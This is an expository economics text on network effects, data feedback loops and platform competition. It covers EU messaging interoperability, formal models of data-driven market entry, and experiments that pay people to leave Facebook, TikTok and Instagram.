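Congestion makes a network less valuable as it grows. A large network may attract more junk messages, or so many posts that each one gets less attention. This helps a small rival at first, but as people switch to it, the old network becomes less crowded and the new one more crowded, so those who remain have less reason to switch. Congestion therefore tends to produce several networks of moderate size rather than a new monopoly.

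Newcomers are the easiest people for an entrant to win because they have no contacts to lose. But if they mainly want to reach people already on the old network, they will join that network anyway. Even if every newcomer chose the entrant, and newcomers replaced 5 percent of users each year, the entrant would take more than eleven years to pass 44 percent of users. Its prospects are much better if newcomers care mostly about reaching each other, as a new class of schoolchildren might. It then has to win 44 percent of the class, and the habits of existing users hardly matter.

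### Connecting rival networks

Interoperability removes the coordination problem. If the two messaging services connect fully, a user of either can reach the whole population. The new service is worth 50·t euros to her and the old one 40·t, whatever anyone else does. The first person to switch therefore gains as much as the last, and the 44 percent barrier disappears.

The European Union has tried this remedy on WhatsApp. Its Digital Markets Act, a law on very large platforms, requires Meta to connect WhatsApp and Messenger, free of charge, to any messaging service in the EU that makes a reasonable request. The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* gives the timetable for WhatsApp: one-to-one messages from March 2024, group chats from September 2025, and voice and video calls from September 2027.

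No rival was connected to WhatsApp for the first twenty months of the obligation. Two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched in November 2025. BirdyChat is a Latvian app for work conversations, and Haiket specialises in voice messages with automatic transcription. Meta (2026) reported in March that Haiket was still in advanced beta testing. On 4 December 2026, WhatsApp users in Europe became able to share group chats with people on BirdyChat, by then renamed Balsio, but not on any other app. Meta had named only two partners since the obligation began, and neither was a major rival (Stan, 2026).

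There are hardly any figures on take-up, and the closest come from BirdyChat itself. PPC Land's *BirdyChat opens to 50K waitlist with WhatsApp interoperability in Europe* (2026) reports that 50,000 people had joined the app's waiting list when it opened to everyone in May 2026, and that about 40 million European WhatsApp users were to see a banner about it in their settings. Neither number measures how many people use the connection. The Commission says it monitors take-up, but its April 2026 review of the law gave no user numbers for the messaging rule.

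That review, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), treats the two launches as confirmation of demand for interoperability but says it is too soon to judge the rule's effect. The launches show that two start-ups wanted access to WhatsApp's users, but they are poor evidence that those users want to be reached. Several established messaging companies that had expressed interest had still not connected.

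The design of the connection may explain part of this. People on another app can reach only those WhatsApp users who have turned on third-party chats, and the setting is off by default. Digitec's *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing* objected that each contact would first have to find the setting and change it. In the worked example, the first person to switch to a better service connected this way would gain only if at least 80 percent of the people she talks to had turned the setting on.

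A connection between the two services can strengthen the incumbent if only some users turn it on. Suppose that 10 percent of the old service's users have done so. Anyone who stays can turn it on and reach everybody, but anyone who moves can reach only the people on the new service and that 10 percent. The entrant then needs about 78 percent of the population before moving is worthwhile, compared with 44 percent if there were no connection. If the connection were on for everyone from the start, there would be no barrier.

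The Commission also considered extending the rule from messaging to social networks such as Facebook and TikTok. A study it commissioned found this technically feasible, with varying degrees of difficulty, but the evidence on demand was mixed. MLex's *Social media platform interoperability not a priority for users, EU study says* (2026) reports that the study also identified a risk of further entrenching strong positions. The Commission decided an extension would be premature. Agustín Reyna, the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, regretted the decision and saw a lot of value in letting people on different social media follow each other's activities. Surveys may understate that value, since few people have ever used social networks that connect to each other.

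### Large shares, lasting shares and power over price

A network with a large market share can still lose it, and even a network that keeps its share for years may be unable to charge its users. Suppose that everyone still uses the old messaging service, and that a free rival of equal quality is available but has no users. How much the old service can charge depends on whether its users can organise a move to the rival.

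If users can't coordinate a move to a free rival, each expects the rest to stay. Charging still drives some of them to the rival, which becomes more useful as they join. The incumbent earns the most at about 4.88 euros a month and keeps 79 percent of the population at that price. Without a rival, it would have charged 8.89 euros. So a rival that starts with no users nearly halves the price, but the incumbent still has considerable pricing power.

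If users can easily agree to leave together, the incumbent can charge no more than their switching cost. If that cost is equivalent to 1 euro a month, a price of 2 euros would drive all of them away. As long as the service is free, this incumbent may keep all its users for decades, and so may one whose users cannot easily leave together. Their market shares would be identical, and only a price rise or a fall in quality would reveal the difference.

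Craigslist seems to have both a lasting market share and some pricing power. Its high profit margin is consistent with pricing power, though a site that costs very little to run can have a high margin at modest prices. Hagiu expects platforms with strong network effects to charge higher fees as users come to depend on them, citing Amazon, the delivery company DoorDash and the Singapore property site PropertyGuru.

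GitHub, where programmers store and share code, is a clear example of a large network with little power. It had 28 million developers when Microsoft agreed to buy it for 7.5 billion dollars in 2018. The European Commission was concerned that Microsoft would use GitHub to favour its own technology at the expense of GitHub's users. According to Biglaiser and colleagues, Microsoft replied that these users were sophisticated, knew the alternatives and could easily move if the service got worse. The Commission's market investigation supported this, and the Commission approved the purchase because developers were "willing and able to switch to other platforms". This was a forecast of what users would do, and it would deter Microsoft from making the service worse only if Microsoft believed it too.

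## Theory: firms that improve by learning from their users' data

A rival needs equally useful data to catch up with a firm that has learned from usage data. It may be able to buy the data, or gather them by charging low prices for a few years, which seems easier than winning over the users of an established network. Economists who have modelled this kind of competition disagree about how safe the firm with the data lead is. Their answers depend mainly on whether firms can compete on price, how soon firms stop learning from more data, and how much users' tastes differ.

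### Competing for customers and their data

Hagiu and Wright published a model of competition on price in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2023, three years after circulating a draft. Two firms sell a similar product to the same customers every year. To each customer, firm i's product is worth

sᵢ + fᵢ(Nᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the product's value without any data, and Nᵢ is the number of years the firm has served the market. The learning curve fᵢ rises with Nᵢ until the firm has nothing left to learn. Every customer gets the same improvements, so this is across-user learning. Customers have identical tastes and can switch firms each year at no cost, so they all choose the firm that offers better value for money.

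Suppose learning adds 5 euros to the product's yearly value after one year of serving the market, 10 euros after two years, and nothing more after that. Supplying a customer costs 20 euros a year. The incumbent has learned all it can. An entrant has no data, but its product would be 2 euros better than the incumbent's if neither firm had any.

In the first year, the entrant's product is worth 8 euros less than the incumbent's. The incumbent can sell at 20 euros without making a loss, so the entrant has to charge 12 euros to win customers. By the second year it has learned half of what there is to learn, so it can charge 17 euros. From the third year its product is better than the incumbent's, and it can charge 22 euros. Serving a customer also costs the entrant 20 euros a year, so it loses 8 euros per customer in the first year and 3 euros in the second, then earns 2 euros in every later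 year. If a euro received next year is worth 90 cents today, the plan is worth 5.50 euros per customer, so the entrant goes ahead.

The firm with less data would break even if its product were only 1.45 euros better. The data gap is worth 10 euros at the start, but it counts for much less because it lasts only two years. Hagiu and Wright showed that, in general, the firm whose product creates more value over time, including value from future learning, wins and then keeps winning every year.

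This result holds only if firms can sell below cost and fund the losses. If both products had to be free, customers would compare them as they are today, and the entrant would need to be 10 euros better from the outset.

### What a data leader can charge

Once both firms have learned all they can, the winner's margin is only the difference between the two products' total values, which is 2 euros in the example. If the products were equally good, competition would push the price down to cost.

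A network leader is in a stronger position against an equal rival than a leader that learns from its users' data. In the messaging example, the incumbent could charge 4.88 euros a month even though a rival of equal quality was free, because its users expected each other to stay. Hagiu and Wright's basic model does not include such expectations.

However, a data leader's rival may never get the chance to learn. Suppose an entrant's product is identical to the incumbent's except that the entrant has no data, and the incumbent can charge 30 euros. The entrant could catch up by charging 10 euros one year and 15 euros the next, but the products would then be the same, and competition would force both firms to sell at their cost of 20 euros. Because the entrant would never recover its losses, it stays out, and the incumbent keeps its margin of 10 euros indefinitely. Even an entrant whose product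 is 1 euro better stays out, although the threat of its entry cuts the incumbent's margin to 4.50 euros.

A data lead can therefore give a firm lasting pricing power, even over a rival with a better basic product. In this example, customers gain nothing from the incumbent's learning, because it raises both the product's value to them and its price by 10 euros. Hagiu and Wright expect customers to get some of the benefit under more general forms of competition.

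The leader's margin lasts only until its rival has equivalent data. If the rival could buy that data, the price would immediately fall to 20 euros. By contrast, a rival messaging service with a perfect copy of the incumbent's software would still have no users.

### Learning about one customer at a time

If the same 10 euros come instead from within-user learning, as with a thermostat, the switching cost is 5 euros of yearly value after one year of use and 10 euros after two.

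In the model, the incumbent earns less from such customers, because it can charge them only 21.45 euros, compared with 30 euros under across-user learning. A customer who moves to an equally good rival gets a worse product for two years, a loss worth 14.50 euros in today's money. After that, both firms know her equally well and compete for her at 20 euros. Avoiding a margin of 1.45 euros above that price every year is also worth 14.50 euros today, so she would leave if the incumbent charged more than 21.45 euros.

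A customer has no such option under across-user learning, because her data alone make no noticeable difference to the rival's product. Hagiu and Wright proved that, when the learning curves are the same, the winner always earns more from across-user learning than from within-user learning, as long as one of the firms still has something to learn. They concluded that a position built on across-user learning should be easier to defend.

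The comparison assumes that customers plan years ahead. If they look only at this year's product and price, the incumbent can charge 30 euros in both cases. Probably few people think about future bargaining power when they choose a thermostat, but a large company choosing a supplier of customised AI might.

### When users have to guess what others will do

In these examples, customers don't need to consider what others buy. But Hagiu and Wright found that a coordination problem can arise in two situations. One is when a product keeps improving after people buy it. Someone who buys a connected device that will last five years cares how many others buy it, because their data will make it better.

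The other case is when across-user and within-user learning occur together, and it can arise even if the services are free. For example, two new search engines might start with no data. After the first year, other people's data adds 4 euros a year to the value of the engine they all used, and each person's own history adds 2 euros a year to the value of the engine she used. If everyone expects everyone else to choose the first engine, the second can fail even when it is up to 1.80 euros a year better.

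A person could use the better engine for a year and then join everyone else on the other one, but she would have no history there. That would cost her 2 euros in the second year, worth 1.80 euros today, which is more than she gained in the first year. If either kind of learning were missing, users would choose the better engine.

Hagiu and Wright thought that Google probably benefits from this effect, even though anyone can try Microsoft's Bing for free. But Hagiu's 2024 slides listed Google search as a product for which coordination is irrelevant. Whether Google benefits depends on how much a person's own history improves her results.

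Users may also be unaware of the loop. Hagiu and Wright argued that people understand why a messaging app needs other users, but are less likely to notice that a product improves through other people's data. They are therefore more likely to compare products by their current quality, which makes it easier to enter against an incumbent with a data loop than against one with network effects. But this can also hurt an entrant with little data, because users overlook how good its product could become.

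### A free service whose users differ

Many search engines, social platforms and chatbots charge most users nothing, so an entrant can't undercut them. Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel (2026) modelled this case in *When does quality beat data?*, allowing for differences in taste. In their model, users are spread evenly along a line from the entrant at one end to the incumbent at the other, and a service suits users less the farther they are from it. The entrant has better basic quality, and the incumbent has a stock of old data. Both services also learn immediately from their current users.

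In any period, the entrant's share of users is

1/2 + (quality lead − β × gap in old data) / (2 × (θ − β))

The gap in old data is how much more data the incumbent still has from earlier periods than its rival. The value of data, β, is how much users gain from one period's data on the whole population. Differentiation, θ, is how much users care about having a service that suits their taste.

Suppose the entrant has a quality lead of 0.1 and differentiation is 1. The incumbent starts with half a period's worth of data on the whole population, and data lose half their value each period, so its data advantage in the first period is 0.25. If the value of data is 0.6, the entrant's first share is 1/2 + (0.1 − 0.15)/0.8, or about 44 percent. By the second period, the incumbent's original data have lost more value and the entrant has some data of its own, so the gap narrows to about 0.19 and the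 entrant's share rises to 48 percent. Its share reaches 54 percent in the third period and 100 percent in the eighth.

If the value of data is 0.8, the entrant starts with 25 percent of the users. The incumbent then collects more data than the entrant, which widens the gap to 0.375 and leaves the entrant with no users in the second period. The table shows the entrant's share for four values of data.

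| Value of data | First period | Second period | Third period | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 52% | 55% | 57% | 62.5% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 48% | 54% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The threshold between the two outcomes is

quality lead / incumbent's initial data + differentiation × (1 − share of data value retained)

which here is 0.1/0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.7. Below 0.7 the entrant gains users over time, and above it the incumbent does. When data are worth less than 0.45, neither service takes the whole market, because some users always prefer the one that suits them.

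A data leader can therefore lose even if it starts with a majority of users. At a value of 0.6, the incumbent starts with 56 percent of users and ends with none. The threshold would rise from 0.7 to 0.8 if data kept 40 percent of their value instead of 50, so an entrant has a better chance when data go out of date quickly.

Stronger tastes also help the entrant. If differentiation rises from 1 to 1.2, the threshold again becomes 0.8. Near the threshold the entrant has the smaller share, so the users who are undecided have tastes closer to the entrant's service. The more they care about taste, the more data the incumbent needs to keep them.

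Halaburda and colleagues also allowed the services to sell users' personal data, which acts as a price because it makes users worse off. In the example, if the value of data is 0.8, the incumbent can make each user almost 0.05 worse off without losing the market, which is about half the entrant's quality lead. If the value is 0.9, it can make them worse off by twice as much. A data leader close to the threshold has hardly any pricing power, even if it has most of the users.

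### Whether more valuable data help the leader

Halaburda and colleagues found that making data more valuable strengthens the incumbent, but Hagiu and Wright found in their published paper that it can help the entrant. Halaburda and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their assumption that users have different tastes, though a simpler explanation is that the two results concern different data.

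Suppose learning can add up to 10 euros to the value of each product, and the incumbent has already gained 8 and the entrant 2. If all data became twice as valuable, the incumbent's lead would grow from 6 to 12 euros. If only new data became twice as valuable, the incumbent could add 4 more euros and reach 12, while the entrant could add 16 and reach 18 because it has more left to learn.

Hagiu and Wright's published result is about new data. In the model of Halaburda and colleagues, when data is more valuable, so is the data the incumbent already holds. Hagiu and Wright's draft also covers that case and finds that the firm further along its learning curve benefits, even though all customers have the same tastes. The two papers therefore agree more than they seem to. Better software for analysing old data would tend to help an incumbent, while a new sensor that collects richer data from now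 on would tend to help an entrant.

A technology that lets both firms learn from less data can help either the leader or the firm behind, depending on how much they have already learned. Many learning curves are probably S-shaped, with little improvement until a firm has a minimum amount of data, then rapid progress, then hardly any. If neither firm has reached the steep part, a technology that brings both closer to it helps the leader, because its advantage arrives sooner. Once both are on the steep part, a technology that lets them finish learning with less data helps the firm behind, because the leader has less time to benefit from its lead.

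### The case that data entrench leaders

Some researchers think that data protect leaders much more than Hagiu and Wright's model suggests. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, modelled two firms that compete by investing in quality while prices stay fixed. Each earns revenue in proportion to its users, as a service funded by advertising might. In one of their examples, improving quality by x costs a firm

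x²/2 + 0.4·x·(1 − D)

where D was its share of users in the previous period. An improvement of 0.5 costs 0.125 for a firm that had every user and 0.325 for one that had none.

The firm with more users can improve its service more cheaply, which brings it still more users. Prüfer and Schottmüller showed that, given enough time, the market tips from almost any starting point. Users pick the better service in each period, so they don't have to guess what others will do. After the rival gives up, the leader has little reason to keep improving, since it could cheaply defeat any comeback. An entrant with better technology may stay out for the same reason.

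The leader can also use its data in other markets, which Prüfer and Schottmüller call a domino effect. If data from one market make it cheaper to improve a product in another, a firm that dominates the first has an advantage in the second. Some older businesses can't respond by collecting user data of their own. The publisher of a paper map, for example, gets no record of how people use the map.

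In *Regulating the Feedback Effect*, Mayer-Schönberger argued that economies of scale and network effects have long favoured large firms, but small firms could still overtake them with better ideas, as Google overtook Yahoo. With machine learning, he argued, more innovation comes from analysing feedback, such as which recommended songs people play. Large firms have the most feedback, so innovation now adds to their lead instead of threatening it. He also warned that if everyone relied on the same recommendation system, one hidden error could affect a whole market.

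Gregory, Henfridsson and colleagues, in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence and Data Network Effects*, proposed a broader theory in which a platform becomes more valuable to each user as it learns from data to make faster and more accurate predictions. They expect the effect to be stronger when the platform has plenty of good data, is useful and easy to use, handles personal data acceptably and can explain its predictions. One of the researchers told IESE Insight, a business school publication, that such effects make winner-takes-all markets more likely.

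That conclusion goes beyond Gregory and colleagues' theory, which includes no rivals or prices. They explain why users might value a platform more, but leave the link to competitive advantage for future research. Their theory covers both across-user and within-user learning, which have different effects on what a leader can charge. They acknowledge that learning from users can make a product worse. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, quickly picked up racist and abusive language from people on Twitter.

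Prüfer and Schottmüller's result is harder to dismiss because it follows from an explicit model of competition. But they acknowledge that it requires quality to have no upper limit. If there were a limit, the leader would improve more slowly as it got close, and a smaller firm that always kept some loyal users would catch up. The model's assumption of fixed prices also matters, because the entrant in the first example won by selling below cost. And a small firm in the model can't slowly build up a useful stock of data, because only the previous period's users affect its costs.

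In Hagiu and Wright's model, the market also ends up with a single firm, because all customers are alike. The two models differ on whether a worse firm can keep out one that would eventually serve users better. For a free service that improves steadily and has no obvious limit to its quality, Prüfer and Schottmüller's assumptions may well be more realistic.

Mayer-Schönberger describes recommendation systems as improving with each additional piece of feedback. His argument loses its force wherever the learning curve soon goes flat.

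### Making leaders share their data

If a rival mainly lacks data, a natural remedy is to make the leader share its own. Suppose the incumbent in the first example has to give its data to the entrant after one year. If their products are otherwise identical, the price falls from 30 to 20 euros in the second year and stays there, so each customer saves 10 euros a year.

If the entrant's product is 2 euros better, however, the rule delays entry. The entrant would have entered immediately at 12 euros without the rule, but now it prefers to wait for free data, and the incumbent can charge 28 euros in the meantime. Customers are 8 euros worse off in the first year and no better off later than they would have been without the rule.

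Hagiu and Wright concluded that compulsory data sharing helps customers if the firm receiving the data is far enough behind, but can hurt them if that firm would otherwise have competed for customers. In this example, any loss to customers happens once while any gain recurs every year, which favours sharing if regulators can't tell which case they face.

In the model of Halaburda and colleagues, a single transfer of the incumbent's initial data lets the better service take the entire market. If the two firms continuously share data with each other, the entrant gets 55 percent of the market and the incumbent 45 percent, however valuable data is. Users are better off with continuous sharing because more of them can use the service that suits them. The researchers call this policy rather extreme and perhaps impractical, since it would create privacy, security and intellectual property problems.

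Prüfer and Schottmüller found that data sharing removes the force that tips the market in their model. Sharing could still reduce overall welfare, because two firms then pay for similar improvements, but their simulations suggest that it raises welfare when data matter a great deal.

Mayer-Schönberger proposed that firms above a certain market share, for instance 10 percent, should give competitors a random, anonymised sample of their data, with the sample growing as the firm's share grows. How well this works again depends on the learning curve. If a small sample is enough to build a good product, the policy would nearly close the quality gap, but many rivals could probably have collected that much data themselves. If quality keeps rising with more data, rivals need the help more, but a sample closes less of the gap.

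Privacy rules can have the opposite effect and protect the leader, even when they apply equally to both firms. Hagiu and Wright point out that limiting new data collection does not affect an incumbent that has nothing left to learn, but it slows down an entrant that still has to learn.

### The two mechanisms compared

Hagiu and Wright think policymakers should worry less about lock-in from data than from networks. One reason is that rivals can often find substitutes for a leader's data. In speech recognition, public datasets and better algorithms have removed most of the advantage of a firm's own customer data. In other fields, a rival may get enough data from a few large customers, such as hospitals or law firms. Hagiu makes an exception for firms whose customer data are unique, but considers such firms rare.

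Data loops also take more work to maintain than networks, because the firm has to keep collecting and cleaning data and improving its algorithms. Some products barely produce a loop. Furniture makers find it hard to observe how customers use their products, and lenders learn only slowly whether a decision was good. By contrast, every search or song choice reveals what someone wants, and software can learn from it automatically.

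| | Network effect | Data feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Users may stay on a worse service because they expect others to stay | Usually no problem, unless products improve during use or both kinds of learning combine |
| Diminishing returns | New users often still add value to a large network, though less once people can reach everyone they need | More data stop helping once the learning curve goes flat, sometimes after a fairly small number of customers |
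| Running costs | Users create much of the value for each other | The firm has to keep processing data and improving its product |
| Substitutes | A rival needs the users themselves, or a connection to them | A rival may buy data, use public data or develop better algorithms |
| Price | The leader can charge more than an equally good rival that has no users | The leader can charge for its data advantage until a rival has learned as much |

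## Experiments: what keeps people on social platforms

People may stay on a social platform for their friends, or for videos by strangers that would be just as good if none of their friends had an account. Usage figures look the same either way, so researchers have tried to tell these reasons apart by paying people to leave. Meta has also run experiments that change what some of its users see.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

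In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. They recruited 2,743 users through Facebook advertisements and asked how much money each would want to deactivate. The median answer was $100. They then randomly assigned those who asked for less than $102 either to a group that was paid to deactivate or to a comparison group that stayed on Facebook.

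The people who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being. After the experiment, they still used Facebook much less than the comparison group and asked for less money to give it up again.

This last result suggests that the first price partly reflected habit, or a mistaken idea of how bad life without Facebook would be. Neither depends on how many friends use Facebook. The rest could reflect friends or content, because anyone who left lost both while everyone else stayed.

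### Leaving alone and leaving together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated these by asking US college students for more than one price. Their sample included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. If the researchers picked a student for the study, a computer would draw a random amount. If it was more than she had asked for, she would get that amount for leaving. Otherwise she would keep her account and get nothing. This gave students a reason to answer truthfully, because a student who exaggerated her price could only miss an offer she would have liked to accept.

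Each student first stated how much she would have to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. She then stated her price again, this time supposing that the researchers had also offered money to all the other participating students at her university. Finally, she chose between leaving things as they were and having all participating students, herself included, deactivate their accounts. The researchers attached money to one option or the other to find out how much she would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone to deactivate.

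TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave the platform on their own and $39 to leave when their fellow students had the same offer. They would have paid $24 to have everyone leave. Instagram users wanted $47 to leave on their own and $37 when others had the same offer, and would have paid $6 to have everyone leave.

The drop from $55 to $39 measures the network effect among students at the same university. It is 29 percent of the price of leaving on one's own, compared with 21 percent for Instagram. The full network effect is probably larger, because students also have friends elsewhere and some of their fellow students would have refused the money.

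The further fall, from $39 to minus $24, has a different cause. A student who leaves TikTok alone becomes the one person who is not on it. If everyone leaves, there is nothing to miss. Taking a campus without TikTok as zero, the averages imply these values for a TikTok user over four weeks:

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students do not |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −$24 | $39 |
| She does not | −$79 | $0 |

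She is at −$24 when everybody uses TikTok, and leaving alone would make her another $55 worse off, which gives the −$79. The equivalent figure for Instagram is −$53.

Bursztyn and colleagues found that a person is better off using TikTok whatever other people do, by $55 if they use it and by $39 if they don't. Yet that person is $24 worse off when everybody uses it than when nobody does. The researchers call this a product market trap. It resembles the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

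This kind of trap is harder to escape than the coordination problem in the messaging example, where people would gladly switch once enough others had. This student would still want $39 to give up TikTok even if all her fellow students agreed to give it up too. An agreement to leave together would therefore tend to break down unless somebody enforced it.

The table also complicates the idea of a network effect, because in these figures other people's use makes a TikTok account more valuable by making life without one worse. When the other students start using TikTok, a user loses $63 and a non-user loses $79. Having an account rather than none is therefore worth $16 more. That increase is the network effect that shows up in demand, and it allows a platform to charge more.

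A platform can gain users by making things worse for people who don't use it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of TikTok, which hides video comments from people without an account, and X, which blocks them from reading full threads. Among users who would rather their platform did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying. It was the main reason for 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok.

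Users disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. About 60 percent of TikTok users would have paid to have everyone leave the platform. On Instagram, 46 percent would have paid, and the median user wanted $10 in compensation.

### How reliable the prices are

The campus-wide deactivation never took place, because it required two thirds of the students at a university to sign up and no university reached that threshold. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of it happening at 45 percent on average, so they had some reason to take the question seriously. Those who thought it more likely were no keener to keep the platform.

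Selection is a more serious problem, because people who refuse to consider leaving a platform probably value it more. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users who started the surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. The average valuation among volunteers was only minus $6, so the average among all students could easily be positive.

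The TikTok result also depends on the question asked. Although 60 percent of users would have paid for a campus without TikTok for a month, only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. The wider question includes strangers' videos and friends at other universities, which may explain part of the difference.

To check their method, Bursztyn and colleagues asked other students the same questions about map apps. The value of having everyone keep the apps was lower than the price of giving them up alone, but it stayed well above zero, so the method does not produce negative values for every product. The comparison with maps can't rule out that some students would pay to switch off TikTok because they think their classmates spend too much time on it, even if they have no fear of being left out.

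These doubts make the exact amounts uncertain, and for Instagram they also make it uncertain whether the average user is worse off at all. They do much less to weaken the finding that people want far more money to leave by themselves than to leave together. The gap was $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram, and only a very large error would remove it.

### Friends' posts and recommended videos

Meta's own experiments record what people do, so they don't rely on answers to hypothetical questions. The antitrust trial made several of them public. In one, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Facebook showed some users 20 percent more posts from friends and others 20 percent fewer. Time spent on Facebook hardly changed in either group.

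This was a small change for any one user. Original posts by friends now make up less than 15 percent of the posts people see in Facebook's main feed. At 15 percent, cutting friends' posts by one fifth would remove 3 of every 100 posts in the feed, and a competent ranking algorithm would remove the ones the user was least likely to miss. All the user's friends were still on Facebook, and she could still message them or look up their profiles.

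The court wanted to know whether Meta was withholding friends' posts that users would rather see, and the experiment is good evidence that it was not. But the experiment does not show what users would do if their friends closed their accounts. The network effect could be strong even though seeing a few more or fewer of friends' posts makes no difference.

Adding Reels, Instagram's short recommended videos, had a much larger effect. Meta gave Reels to most users and withheld them from a holdout group. Users with Reels spent 48 percent more time on Instagram, opened it over 10 percent more often and were about 5 percent less likely to stop using it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he could think of nothing else that had increased time spent by nearly as much. A similar experiment on Facebook had similar results.

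Users with Reels also spent less time on Instagram's main feed and slightly less on Stories, posts that disappear after a day. Videos by strangers therefore partly replaced posts by friends.

Reels did far more to increase the time people spent on Instagram than to stop them from leaving. Most people in the holdout group kept using the app without Reels, so something else was keeping them there. It was probably their friends, though the experiment did not test this.

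The experiment also combines the value of usage data with a cross-side network effect between viewers and video makers, so the 48 percent does not measure what Instagram gains from the data alone. Reels needs an algorithm that predicts what each person will watch, but it also needs people to make the videos, and they do so because the audience is large. If Meta had withheld Reels from everyone, the algorithm would have had almost nothing to recommend.

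### Advertisements and captive users

Facebook has also run an experiment in which a small group of users sees no ads, and they spend 7 percent more time on the platform. Young people are more sensitive to advertising, but Meta estimated that cutting teenagers' ad load by 80 percent would make them use Facebook only 3 percent more often. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (de Frahan, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which people's use of Facebook and Instagram likewise responded little to ad load. The economist John List, a co-author, was an expert witness for Meta.

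If people respond this weakly, raising ad load is profitable. In the earlier example, an increase from 10 to 15 percent would reduce revenue only if the user cut her scrolling by more than a third. If the time she spends falls in proportion to ad load, the 7 percent result implies a cut of 3 or 4 percent.

One explanation is that the advertisements do little harm, because people can scroll past them and Meta tries to choose ones that will interest each user. In that case, a higher ad load makes the service only slightly worse for users. The other explanation is that people dislike the advertisements but put up with them because their friends don't use other platforms, which would be a sign of pricing power.

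Some evidence suggests that users dislike advertisements. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described ad load to the company's board as a "tax", and the two most common complaints in an Instagram survey were both about seeing too many advertisements. Time spent on a platform isn't enough to determine how much people mind advertisements, because someone who opens Facebook to see her sister's photographs may look at them no matter how many advertisements she has to scroll past.

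The court considered another experiment by List the best single piece of evidence of what people treat as alternatives to Meta's apps. He recruited 6,000 people and tracked how long they spent on each app on their phones. After four weeks, he began paying a randomly chosen group $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. The others received a fixed weekly payment. Over the next four weeks, the people paid to cut back reduced their use of the app by about two thirds.

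List then looked at where the time went. Among individual apps, YouTube gained the most time from both Facebook and Instagram, but people already spent a lot of time on YouTube. He therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of phone time before the payments began. An app that had 5 percent of someone's phone time and received 10 percent of the freed time would score 2. A score above 1 means the app gained more than its usual share.

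| App that gained time | When people cut Facebook | When people cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

A reward of $4 an hour was enough to move two thirds of people's time elsewhere, so most of that time was evidently not captive. If time changes in proportion to the hourly reward, the 7 percent more time that people spend on Facebook without advertisements suggests that the advertisements are a nuisance equivalent to losing about 40 cents an hour. This rough figure combines experiments on different people, but it fits the view that the advertisements are a mild irritation.

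However, nobody in List's experiment had to leave. Someone who went from an hour a day to 20 minutes could still read her messages and see what her friends were doing. The students who wanted about $50 to close their accounts would have lost that contact too. People can therefore move their time fairly easily and still find it hard to leave. Advertising revenue depends mainly on time spent, so users' freedom to move their time limits Meta even if few of them ever close their accounts.

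The FTC objected that a monopolist's customers always look ready to switch, because the monopolist has already raised its price to the point where they start to leave. Economists call inferring competition from this readiness to switch the Cellophane fallacy. The court replied that advertisements affected behaviour too little to distort the evidence much. That is a reasonable answer for ad load, but it does not address weaker privacy or lower spending on the service, which these experiments did not vary.

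### Changing one user at a time

In the company experiments and List's payment experiment, some users faced a change while most of their friends carried on as before. Results from such experiments can be misleading, as the messaging service in the worked example shows. It charges 8.89 euros a month, and two thirds of the population use it. If it tried a price of 10.10 euros on a few people chosen at random, about 62 percent of them would use the service, down from 67 percent, and revenue from the group would rise by 6 percent.

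Charging everyone 10.10 euros would destroy the network, which can't last at any price above 10 euros, even though the test looks like a success. An experiment on a few users can therefore exaggerate a platform's pricing power, because it misses the losses that follow when each departure makes the service worse for other people.

Researchers can seldom compare the two kinds of change on real platforms, but they had a chance in January 2025, when a US law was about to ban TikTok. Shortly before the deadline, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues surveyed 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27 for *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025). Each user stated how much money they would need to give up one other app (Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat) for four weeks.

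She did this for three situations: TikTok remained available, she alone gave it up, or the ban removed it for everyone in the country. If losing TikTok raised her price for the other app, that app was a substitute. The table gives the percentage of people whose price was higher than when TikTok remained available, minus the percentage whose price was lower.

| Other app | She alone loses TikTok | Everyone loses TikTok |
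|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 | 48 |
| YouTube | 24 | 42 |
| Snapchat | −1 | 15 |

Snapchat became a substitute for TikTok when everybody left TikTok, but did not seem to be one when only one person left. In a follow-up survey of 601 users in March 2026, 59 percent of those asked about Snapchat ranked friends moving there as the most important change after a ban. Of those asked about YouTube, 60 percent chose the arrival of video creators. These prices involved real money, since one in ten participants could be selected to carry out a deactivation, and participants thought, on average, that the ban had a 46 percent chance of taking effect.

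Bursztyn and colleagues also studied a two-week challenge at the University of Chicago, in which 808 students agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to a combined hour a day. Among the 106 students with usable records, time on the two apps fell by 32 minutes a day and time on other social apps rose by 27 minutes, offsetting 86 percent of the reduction. The researchers estimated that the equivalent share in earlier experiments on individuals was between 9 and 41 percent.

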